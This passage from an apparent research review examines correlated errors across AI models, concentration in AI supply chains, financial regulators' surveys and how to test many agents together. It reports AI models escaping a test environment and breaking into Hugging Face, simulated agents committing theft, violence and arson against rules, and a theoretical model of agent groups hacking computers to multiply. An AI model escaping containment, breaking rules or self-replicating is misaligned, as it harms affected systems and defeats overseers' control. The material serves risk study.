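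For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, at which three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. But that range comes from earlier research on other questions, and the method raises the models' correlation. Each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen and three forecasters pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.04 for the forecasts, so the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

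The figure of 1.2 therefore fairly describes how little anyone gains by averaging the three forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the models resemble each other more than people do. Showing that would require scoring human forecasters on the same 568 questions in the same way. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to Kim and colleagues' test of 20 models that rated résumés against job descriptions. The researchers measured errors against one set of human ratings, so any oddity in those ratings affects every model's measured error.

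### When every model is wrong

The hospital examples showed that a pairwise correlation does not determine how often a whole group fails. Chen proves this for any group of three or more models, and it holds even when the correlation is zero. Suppose three models answer four equally common kinds of question. All three get the first kind wrong, and only one model gets each of the other kinds wrong, a different model each time. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, instead of an eighth.

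Chen therefore counted joint failures directly, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed and predicted rates matched for two models, but the gap grew with the size of the group, and for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one. The 5.2% estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

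The question format greatly affected how often all the models failed together. On 130 multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, the models never all missed the same question. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked the models to write their answers, all the models failed on the same ten (12.7%). In a large group, some weak model will usually guess the right letter even when no model can really answer the question, so multiple-choice benchmarks can understate how often a whole group fails. They can also make models look alike for trivial reasons. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond their overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on a single small model.

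### What lower correlation buys

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims (4% + 5.8%). Cutting ρ to 0.26 lowers this overlap to 8.2%. Halving both error rates with ρ still at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

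The experiment used 15 open-weight models from five families. To compare families, Gorbett and colleagues trained small classifiers that used each model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, to judge whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Even without them, the benefit of mixing families was at most about one percentage point.

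An organisation choosing a second model to check its first should therefore consider accuracy before who developed the model. For a supervisor worried about many organisations failing at once, ρ matters more, as the effective-number formula shows.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Two models may both get a question wrong because they are alike or because the question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that earlier studies did not clearly separate these causes. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study with Kim, so he is partly re-examining his own work.

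A reanalysis of the Helm and Hugging Face data used a method from educational testing, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, and measured how much correlation between models' errors remained after accounting for both. On Helm, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

However, the difficulty estimates come from the same models, so the method will treat a blind spot that every model shares as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated. As they added models from other developers, the OpenAI models began to look alike again. They also proved that, for any pattern of joint errors, some set of hidden factors can explain it away. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, a richer version of the method found two clusters, which matched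 the models' origins rather than their accuracy or subject strengths. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face and that the Helm data are inconclusive.

Kohli's study partly controls for question difficulty, which it measures independently of the models by how much the hundred human labellers disagreed. Shuffling each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty left an average correlation of 0.06, far below the observed 0.39, so questions that divide people account for little of the judges' shared error. Some questions could still be hard for language models and easy for people, but that kind of shared weakness is close to what monoculture means.

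How much this dispute matters depends on the decision. If all ten triage models miss a rare disease, the hospitals have the same problem whether the models are alike or the disease is hard to spot. The cause matters when the hospitals choose a remedy. Buying from another vendor may help if the models are alike, but it won't if no existing model can recognise the disease.

### Where shared mistakes come from

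Several studies compare models from the same family with models from different ones.

| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 judge configurations | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, 15 open models | 0.36 | 0.26 |

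Models from the same family are more alike in every test, but most of the correlation remains between models from different families. Kohli's three most similar pairs were all between models from different companies, and the most similar were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

Kim and colleagues used regressions to separate provider, architecture and accuracy. On Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed 5 points more often. On Helm, which has more commercial models, the increase was only 2 points for a shared company but more than 13 for the same rise in accuracy. These are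 associations, and the regressions leave between 38% and 66% of the variation unexplained. Goel and colleagues also looked briefly at architecture and concluded that switching to a different design, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models more diverse. Similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests.

Training data is the most obvious possible cause of shared mistakes, since most developers draw on the same public internet, but none of these studies varied the data while holding everything else fixed. Spiro offers indirect evidence. On questions from before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters and the models leaned too far in one direction on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests the models may have absorbed human biases from text, but the correlation rests on only five topics,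 and the pattern disappeared on later questions.

One developer may also train a model on another's outputs. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A match that close would be very hard to explain by shared internet text alone, but outsiders can't tell from the answers whether one model learned from the other or both came from a common source.

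The last possible explanation is that good models converge on the truth. Agreement on right answers is harmless, and every measure that looks only at errors excludes it. But if the answer key has mistakes, some of those right answers are counted as shared errors. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, two perfect models would each score 97% and agree on every supposed error. This could produce some of the link between accuracy and similarity. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect, but that check doesn't rule out a faulty key.

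### From benchmarks to deployed behaviour

A model in use works with a company's own instructions, documents and software, and it may act over hours instead of answering a multiple-choice question. These differences could make two companies' systems less likely to make the same mistakes, or more likely if, for example, both rely on the same search engine. The correlation between models' errors on exam questions might therefore be a poor guide to the correlation in practice.

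Tests of longer tasks support part of this objection. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gave current AI agents 100 tasks in a simulated workplace. The average correlation between two models' success rates across the tasks was 0.37, after correcting for luck between runs, and only one task was never completed by any agent. How well particular models suited particular tasks explained more of the variation in success than task difficulty did. These results are consistent with substantial differences between models, though 0.37 is close to what Kohli found with short questions.

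Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested this idea with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The failures clustered in a few kinds of bug that kept reappearing in supposedly different programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds manual inspection of the faults, because failures that look different can have the same cause.

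The evidence is mixed on whether changing the prompt makes models' mistakes less alike. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a study of 50 models on six tasks that involved predicting outcomes for people, found that rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. In Kohli's test, rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation between models, and asking them to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Both results can be true because a new prompt can change every model's answers in the same direction.

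The objection weakens the numbers more than the general finding. Models share errors in law, mathematics, code, product labels and office work, so at least some of these errors probably persist in deployment. But a correlation of 0.4 on a benchmark doesn't justify using 0.4 in a risk calculation for ten hospitals, because benchmarks count every question equally, while a few dangerous cases matter most to a hospital. Running several vendors' models on the same past cases, each with its user's real instructions and tools, would give a better estimate.

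Past cases often lack a reliable answer key, and agreement between models is a poor substitute. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' mistakes in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. Confidence doesn't solve the problem either, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

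Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. They show each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and the check gave guaranteed lower bounds of 2% to 11% on this share. The check misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, so models that rarely contradict themselves can pass it and still share many errors.

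## Who depends on which models?

A few large companies supply the models and computing power behind many AI products. Public documents are enough to identify these suppliers, but they reveal much less about how much work each model does or how well a particular customer would manage without it.

### Concentration, exposure and substitution

Concentration describes a market as a whole, but customers within it can differ in their exposure. A customer's exposure depends partly on how easily it could switch to an alternative, which supervisors call substitutability.

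Suppose a triage model fails for six hours at two hospitals, each of which receives 20 patients an hour. Nurses at the first hospital can sort 80% of patients by hand, so 24 of the 120 patients have to wait. The second hospital has cut its triage staff and can sort only 30% by hand, so 84 have to wait. The second hospital is 3.5 times as exposed, even though both buy from the same vendor in the same market. If it could switch to another vendor's model in two hours, only 28 of its patients would have to wait.

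The hospital's records show the number of patients, but an assessor would probably need a drill to find out how much the nurses can do by hand and how long a switch takes. British financial regulators already ask for something similar. Firms must identify their important services, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, and show that they can stay within that limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes extending this approach to AI by sorting dependencies according to how critical the service is and how easily the firm could replace the model.

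A substitute that works for one customer may not work for all of them at once. If a vendor with half the market fails, the others would have to double their output to serve everyone. If they can raise it by only 20%, they can serve another 10% of the market, and 40% goes without. Each customer's emergency plan could still look sound when viewed separately, even though all the plans rely on the same spare capacity.

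### How many suppliers there really are

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose that five of ten hospitals buy their triage model from vendor A, three from vendor B and two from vendor C:

HHI = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure, in this case 2.6.

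Now suppose vendor C has no model of its own and builds its product on A's. A's model then serves 70% of the hospitals, and the index rises to 0.58. If A and B also rent their computers from the same cloud company, the whole market depends on one supplier for computing.

| Level | Shares | HHI | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor on the contract | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Underlying model | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
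| Cloud company | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Dependence can also be partial. If C used A's model for only half of its work, the model-level index would be 0.46, or 2.2 effective suppliers.

The index treats separate suppliers as unrelated, although the tests of shared mistakes show that their models often go wrong together. The two measures can be combined. If H is the index, r is the correlation between any two suppliers' errors, and each supplier counts in proportion to its share, then

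effective number of models = 1 / (r + (1 − r)H)

With equal shares, H is 1/N and this becomes the earlier formula. If r is 0.4, close to many of the benchmark results, the three vendors count as 1.6 independent models, or 1.3 if C relies on A. The hidden link makes only a modest difference to shared mistakes because the models were already alike. For outages, which may have little to do with how alike two models are, r could be close to zero, and the fall from 2.6 to 1.7 is the better guide.

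### What a contract leaves out

A hospital that buys from C may have a contract that doesn't mention A. Switching from A to C to spread its risk would not protect the hospital against a fault in A's model, and neither would using A and keeping C as a backup.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of links like this. According to one, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. According to another report, from August 2026, IBM is building OpenAI's models into the platform that its consultants use for clients. Those clients may come to depend on OpenAI even though their contracts are with IBM.

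C could solve part of the problem by naming its suppliers. The hospital would then know its own supply chain, but it still wouldn't know that seven of the ten hospitals run on A's model, because that depends on the other nine hospitals' contracts. Shelby argues that firms can't see such a shared dependence from their own position or mitigate it with their own controls. The claim about mitigation is too strong, since a hospital can limit its own losses by keeping enough nurses.

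Anyone who could collect all ten contracts and trace each product to its model would easily find the shared dependence. A regulator might be able to do this if the law gives it access. It would have to repeat the check, because a vendor can change the model without changing the contract.

### A map made from public documents

Cen and colleagues tried to trace these links across the whole industry without seeing any contracts. They started with 36 large model developers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships and deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, which produced more than 13,000 documents. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each document twice and extracted pairs of organisations and the type and direction of their relationship, such as one company supplying another with chips.

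The unfiltered data contained about 100,000 relationships and 15,406 names. The researchers merged different names for the same company, removed relationships such as rivalry, and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. They also combined reports of the same relationship in the same month. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

Of 50 extracted relationships chosen at random and compared with the original documents, 45 were right in every detail checked, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. This suggests that the language model read the documents accurately. The comparison doesn't measure how many relationships the documents left out, and private deals would be missing altogether.

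A relationship counts once for each month in which the press mentions it, so the 37,472 links include repeats. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and their investment, supply and partnership ties account for at least 134 links. The count therefore partly reflects press attention, and a company that supplies an essential component but gets little coverage could have very few links.

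### Who is at the centre

Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections in the map. Google has the most direct connections, NVIDIA has the most organisations up to two steps downstream, and OpenAI ranks highest on PageRank, which gives more weight to connections with other well-connected organisations.

Counting only direct connections can miss a lot of dependence. When the map includes only supply relationships, Google has 426 connections and Amazon has 198. But 1,018 organisations are within two steps downstream of Amazon, almost as many as the 1,019 for Google. Many organisations that never deal with Amazon may still rely on a company that does.

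Cen and colleagues also calculated an HHI for several parts of the network, using each company's share of the links.

| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 |

The ranking is plausible, with computing the most concentrated and models next. But the figure of 27.6 can't be read as about 28 equal suppliers of AI models, because the network includes customers as well as suppliers. If each link counts for the companies at both ends, a single supplier with 1,000 customers would have only half the total share, and 1/HHI would be about 4 instead of 1. A link also counts the same whether a customer uses a model once a week or a million times a day. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue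 would show more concentration.

They started with 36 developers and take the lower figure of 27.6 as a sign of both concentration and good coverage. This is weak evidence of either, because they searched for those 36 companies by name and would have found many links to them in any market.

Their evidence that concentration is rising is also mixed. The share of links held by the top 10% of companies and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, have both risen since late 2023. But they report that 1/HHI has risen too, which by their own definition means that links are more evenly spread. All three can rise together if many small companies join the network. The gap between the largest companies and the typical one then widens, even as each large company's share of all links shrinks. That smaller share would slightly ease concern about the failure of one large supplier.

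### Looking for chokepoints

A chokepoint is a supplier whose failure would cut off many organisations that have no alternative. Cen and colleagues looked for possible chokepoints by first using an algorithm to group organisations that have many ties to one another into communities. One community included OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and Oracle, and another included Anthropic, Amazon and several US federal agencies. The researchers then counted each organisation's connections to other communities.

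NVIDIA has 165 such connections in the computing part of the network, more than three times as many as AMD, which comes next with 48. The leading companies are closer together in the model part, where OpenAI has 213, Google 177, Anthropic 168 and Meta 104.

These counts identify companies that many others deal with, but they don't show that anyone would be unable to replace them. A software firm connected to both OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to switch between them in an afternoon, or it might have spent a year adapting its product to one. The map would show the same two links either way. A more direct test would be to remove one supplier at a time and count the customers with no working alternative. This requires knowing what each customer uses the supplier for.

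The map's coverage is best near the large model developers, and most of its sources are in English. A supervisor could use it to decide which suppliers to ask about first. The supervisor would have to ask hospitals or banks directly to find out how many of them rely on a particular model.

### What British financial firms report

British regulators have begun to do this. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them completed the full version, with its questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% already had agents in use. Firms could report more than one kind:

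| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Even including plans for the next year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

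Chains of agents that trade or make payments without human involvement therefore seem rare in British finance so far. But the survey counts every firm equally, and 2% of 105 firms is about two. If one of them were a major bank, its agents could matter more than those of all the small firms combined.

Firms already depend heavily on outside suppliers for AI. Third parties provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35%. These increases are approximate because different firms answered in the two years. An assessor should weight systems by importance, because a simple count would understate firms' dependence on third parties for their most important systems.

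The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported with such providers. This figure alone is not enough to calculate the HHI. If the three had equal shares and all the others were tiny, the index would be about 0.21, or 4.8 effective suppliers. If one of them had nearly all of the 79%, the index would be about 0.62, or 1.6 effective suppliers. If a regulator published each provider's share, even without names, readers could calculate the index.

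In the previous survey, the top three providers made up 44% of reported model providers in 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). By the same reasoning, this is equivalent to between 5 and 16 equal suppliers. The figure is a poor guide to today's market, though. Foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), so many of the models counted were probably older and more specialised kinds. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the systems firms reported.

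Both figures are also shares of relationships, which can differ greatly from shares of use. A bank that sends 99% of its work to one provider's model and 1% to another's has one relationship with each. To measure shares of use, a regulator would need to know how many requests each firm sends to each model, and which services depend on the answers.

Many firms have limited knowledge of the systems they buy. Only 24% said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. DIGIT reports that 34% named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI. All these answers come from the firms themselves, and a firm can't report that two of its vendors use the same model if it doesn't know.

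### Shared providers in the minutes and at the ECB

The Bank of England and the FCA convene the AI Consortium, a group of industry members and academics. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, report that the leaders of the group's workshop on concentration surveyed people in their professional network. They concluded that concentration arises from the nature of AI provision, especially in models and computing, where firms have few alternatives.

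Someone asked whether it matters how a firm gets its model, suggesting that software the supplier runs as an online service may be harder to replace than a model the firm runs itself. Members said their survey indicated greater reliance on such services. The suggestion makes sense for outages, because a firm with its own copy can keep using it when the developer's servers are down. But the copy would still contain any mistakes that were already in the model.

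The minutes contain no figures from the survey, and people in the members' network may not be typical. The members' views do not represent Bank or FCA policy. They are useful mainly as testimony from people who buy and sell these systems, since the consortium includes staff from large banks and Amazon Web Services.

Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on a "small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk for companies and public authorities.

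The same issue includes Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. If a bank used AI to score loans and a fund used it to research shares, an outage at a shared provider would disrupt both. A supervisor who compared only firms with similar uses of AI would miss this shared risk.

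The paper also describes indirect exposure through the companies that a financial institution deals with. For example, a bank that uses no AI might lend to 100 online shops that order stock through the same AI purchasing agent. If the agent failed before Christmas, some shops might miss their repayments. The bank's list of AI suppliers would be empty, so a supervisor would have to look at its borrowers as well.

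Indirect exposure of this kind is probably still limited, since only about 20% of EU enterprises used any AI in 2025, though that was up 6.5 percentage points from a year earlier. An indicator in the paper suggests that a sizeable share of companies, mainly in information technology and finance, are exposed to the opportunities and risks of AI. Because the indicator covers opportunities too, it does not measure what those companies would lose if a particular provider failed. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

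### When a shared provider fails

A backup model can lose much of its benefit if it depends on the same company as the main model. Suppose a bank's main and backup models are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year, but if half of each model's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they share, that rises to about 44 hours.

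Firms need records of real incidents to replace such assumptions with evidence. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This is one of the most widely covered incidents in Cen and colleagues' data. In the map's supply network, 942 organisations lie within two steps downstream of Hugging Face. That figure indicates how far a serious fault there might reach, but it doesn't count the organisations the breach harmed. The dataset has 35 documents about the incident but no field for lost service, its duration or its cost, so an assessor can't calculate anyone's exposure from it.

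An outage is easy to notice. Shelby describes a case that is harder to detect, in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed the model or because the customers have changed. Suppose that for 30 days the model at one of the two hospitals puts 2% of patients in the wrong category, while the hospital's records show that the model was available the whole time. At 20 patients an hour, that would be 288 patients, more than three times as many as had to wait at the worse-prepared hospital during the six-hour outage.

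In their workshop on contagion, members of the AI Consortium similarly distinguished a provider's outage, which could spread problems within minutes, from correlated errors, which could build up slowly and might become apparent only when someone compares firms. They also observed that testing for contagion could require several firms to take part together.

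## How can many models be tested together?

To set up a joint test, the tester has to decide which agents take part, how many there are and in what proportions, which agents can contact which others, and what information they have. The tester also chooses how long the test runs, what shock to apply, how to measure failure and how many times to repeat the test. Nearly all the evidence on how much these choices matter comes from simulations and theory.

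### A shortage of saline

This section uses an example with invented numbers. Ten hospitals use AI purchasing agents to buy saline, the salt solution in most drips. Each agent normally orders 100 bags a day, and three suppliers together deliver all 1,000. Then a flood closes one supplier's factory, and deliveries fall to 700 bags a day. A hospital can still treat its urgent cases with 50 bags a day, so 700 bags are enough for the urgent cases at all ten.

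Some agents run on a model that keeps ordering 100 bags. The others run on a model that orders 200 after news of a shortage, to offset the expected cut. The suppliers ration their stock in proportion to orders. If k agents double their orders, each steady agent receives 700/(10 + k) bags, and each doubling agent receives twice as many.

| Agents that double their orders | Bags for each steady agent | Bags for each doubling agent | Hospitals below 50 bags |
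|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 47 | 93 | 5 |
| 8 | 39 | 78 | 2 |
| 10 | – | 70 | 0 |

If a tester ran ten steady agents, and then ten doubling agents, no hospital would run short in either test. But an even mix of the two leaves five hospitals short. Testers therefore can't work out the result for a mixed group by averaging the results for its members.

### Which agents, and in what proportions

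The tester can start with the mix of agents in actual use, but should also try similar mixes. For example, if four of the ten hospitals use the doubling model, the test shows no problem, but if one more switched to it, five would fall below the line.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared four simulated towns that each ran on a different model with a fifth that ran on a mixture of all four. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. All five towns had the same rules and starting conditions, and ran for 15 days. Each had ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools. The agents could talk, trade credits and pass laws by vote. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade it. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

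| Town | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, and 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes kept rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, and every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and little coordination |
| Mixed | 3 | Crimes rose quickly and then levelled off |

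The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. If each model had survived at the same rate as in its own town, five agents would have lived, but only three did.

Some models also behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents committed violence, theft or arson in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents, and rose from 0.4% to 0.5% for GPT-5-mini agents and from zero to 0.04% for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on how the agents around it behave.

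The Grok result best supports this conclusion. At the rate in the Grok-only town, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations, but they committed 10. However, the Grok-only town lasted just four days, so its rate describes the start of a run, when crime in the mixed town was also rising fastest. The change among Claude agents is very weak evidence because it consists of three violations by one agent. Agents running the same model could also differ a lot within one town. In the mixed town, one Gemini agent broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and another in 0.6%, a bigger gap than any change between towns.

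Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the broad outcome was consistent but the numbers varied. They publish figures from one run of each. They used the developers' cheaper models rather than the strongest ones, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking. Because there was only one mixed town, nobody can tell whether a slightly different mix would have saved more or fewer agents.

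### How many agents

In the saline example, a hundred hospitals would end up with the same shares as ten if the proportions of agents and the supply per hospital were the same. The number of agents matters when they can achieve something together that a smaller group can't, for instance by pooling what they know about each supplier's stock.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, present a purely theoretical model of a more alarming case, in which a group of AI agents tries to break into computers to run more agents there. In each period the group loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because defenders shut them down, and makes one joint attempt to expand. In a group of N agents, the attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κN new agents. On average, the group grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

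If the agents worked separately, a larger group would gain more members and lose more in the same proportion, so there would be no critical size. If they share discoveries, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success rises with the size of the group:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N₀/N)ᵝ

Here p₀ is the chance of success in a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much extra agents help. In the example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time for the group to grow. With β at 0.035, doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only 2.4%, but the group still starts to grow once it has more than about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the group shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in groups of any size.

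The figure of 463 depends heavily on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws. The values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Over that range, the threshold in the example falls from about 1,800 agents to about 90. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that three group sizes are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The test also did not involve setting up new agents. There may also be no threshold. In one variant, where a shared communication channel or evaluator limits the group's useful work, groups of every size shrink if β is low enough. In another, agents in large groups interfere with one another, and only groups of between about 760 and 2,610 agents grow.

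Whatever the exact number, they want developers to add agents step by step in a controlled environment, measure how ability changes with group size, and repeat this for each new generation of models. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups on security tasks stop at 16 agents.

### Who can contact whom, and in what order

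In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept the agents fixed and changed only how they were connected. Four agents running on the same model judged 5,760 invented loan applications, one each in the role of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. In the sequential version, which has 24 possible speaking orders, each agent read the opinions of those before it, and the last agent made the decision.

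| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Changing the order moved the small model's approval rate by 59 percentage points and the two larger models' rates by about 21 or 22. Testers who each tried only one order could have reported very different rates for the small model.

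Reordering the agents changes both who speaks first and who makes the decision, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. Keeping the same agent last would fix the decision-maker and leave six orders for the other three, so any remaining variation would come from the discussion alone.

In a parallel version, the four agents gave their opinions without seeing each other's, and a judge running on the same model combined them. Order no longer mattered, but the small model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model approved 82% overall, from 75% of those with low scores to 90% of those with high scores.

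Results from Bajaj and colleagues show that safety depends on both how agents are connected and the size of the model, although they argue that it does not depend on size. The larger models were much less sensitive to order, and the larger Llama model did not approve nearly everyone. Agents on large models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% for the small model. Bajaj and colleagues attribute this to later agents following earlier ones, but four copies of one capable model might also agree because each would have reached the same view alone. Comparing each agent's opinion in the sequential version with its opinion in the parallel one would show how much of the agreement is due to imitation.

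Ten agents can speak in more than 3.6 million orders, so a tester can't try them all. It makes sense to test the order the real system uses, then orders with the most and least cautious agents first and last, and then a random sample of other orders.

What the agents know matters as much as whom they can contact. Suppose four of the ten purchasing agents double their orders and the other six can see this. At first no hospital is short, but if one of the six copies them, five hospitals fall below 50 bags. If all six copy them, every hospital gets 70 bags again, but the suppliers now face orders for 2,000 bags a day. The tester should therefore record whether agents in the real market can see each other's orders, and how quickly.

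### The shock and the length of the test

A test needs runs without a shock, for comparison, and runs with shocks of several sizes. If the flood cut saline deliveries by 10% instead of 30%, at most one hospital would fall short, whatever the mix of agents. A tester who tried only the smaller cut might see little reason for concern.

Testers can also choose shocks that help separate the causes of joint failure. A faulty update to every copy of one model is a common shock, while a false report of a shortage, given to a single agent, can reveal contagion. The tester can run the false report twice, with and without messages between agents. If more hospitals run short only when the agents can exchange messages, the messages caused the extra shortages. The Emergence World platform can stage such events, including a rogue agent or a sudden scarcity, but the published comparison varied only the models.

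A test also has to run long enough to use up any reserves. Suppose each hospital has 200 bags in store and keeps using 100 a day. With five doubling agents, the other five hospitals receive 47 bags a day and make up the difference from their stores. They first have fewer than 50 bags to use on the fifth day, so a three-day test would miss the problem.

Some failures show up sooner. In Emergence World, the differences between towns were clear within the first week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a short early period might predict how a longer run will end. To test this, they would need to make predictions first and then check them against many new runs.

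### What to measure

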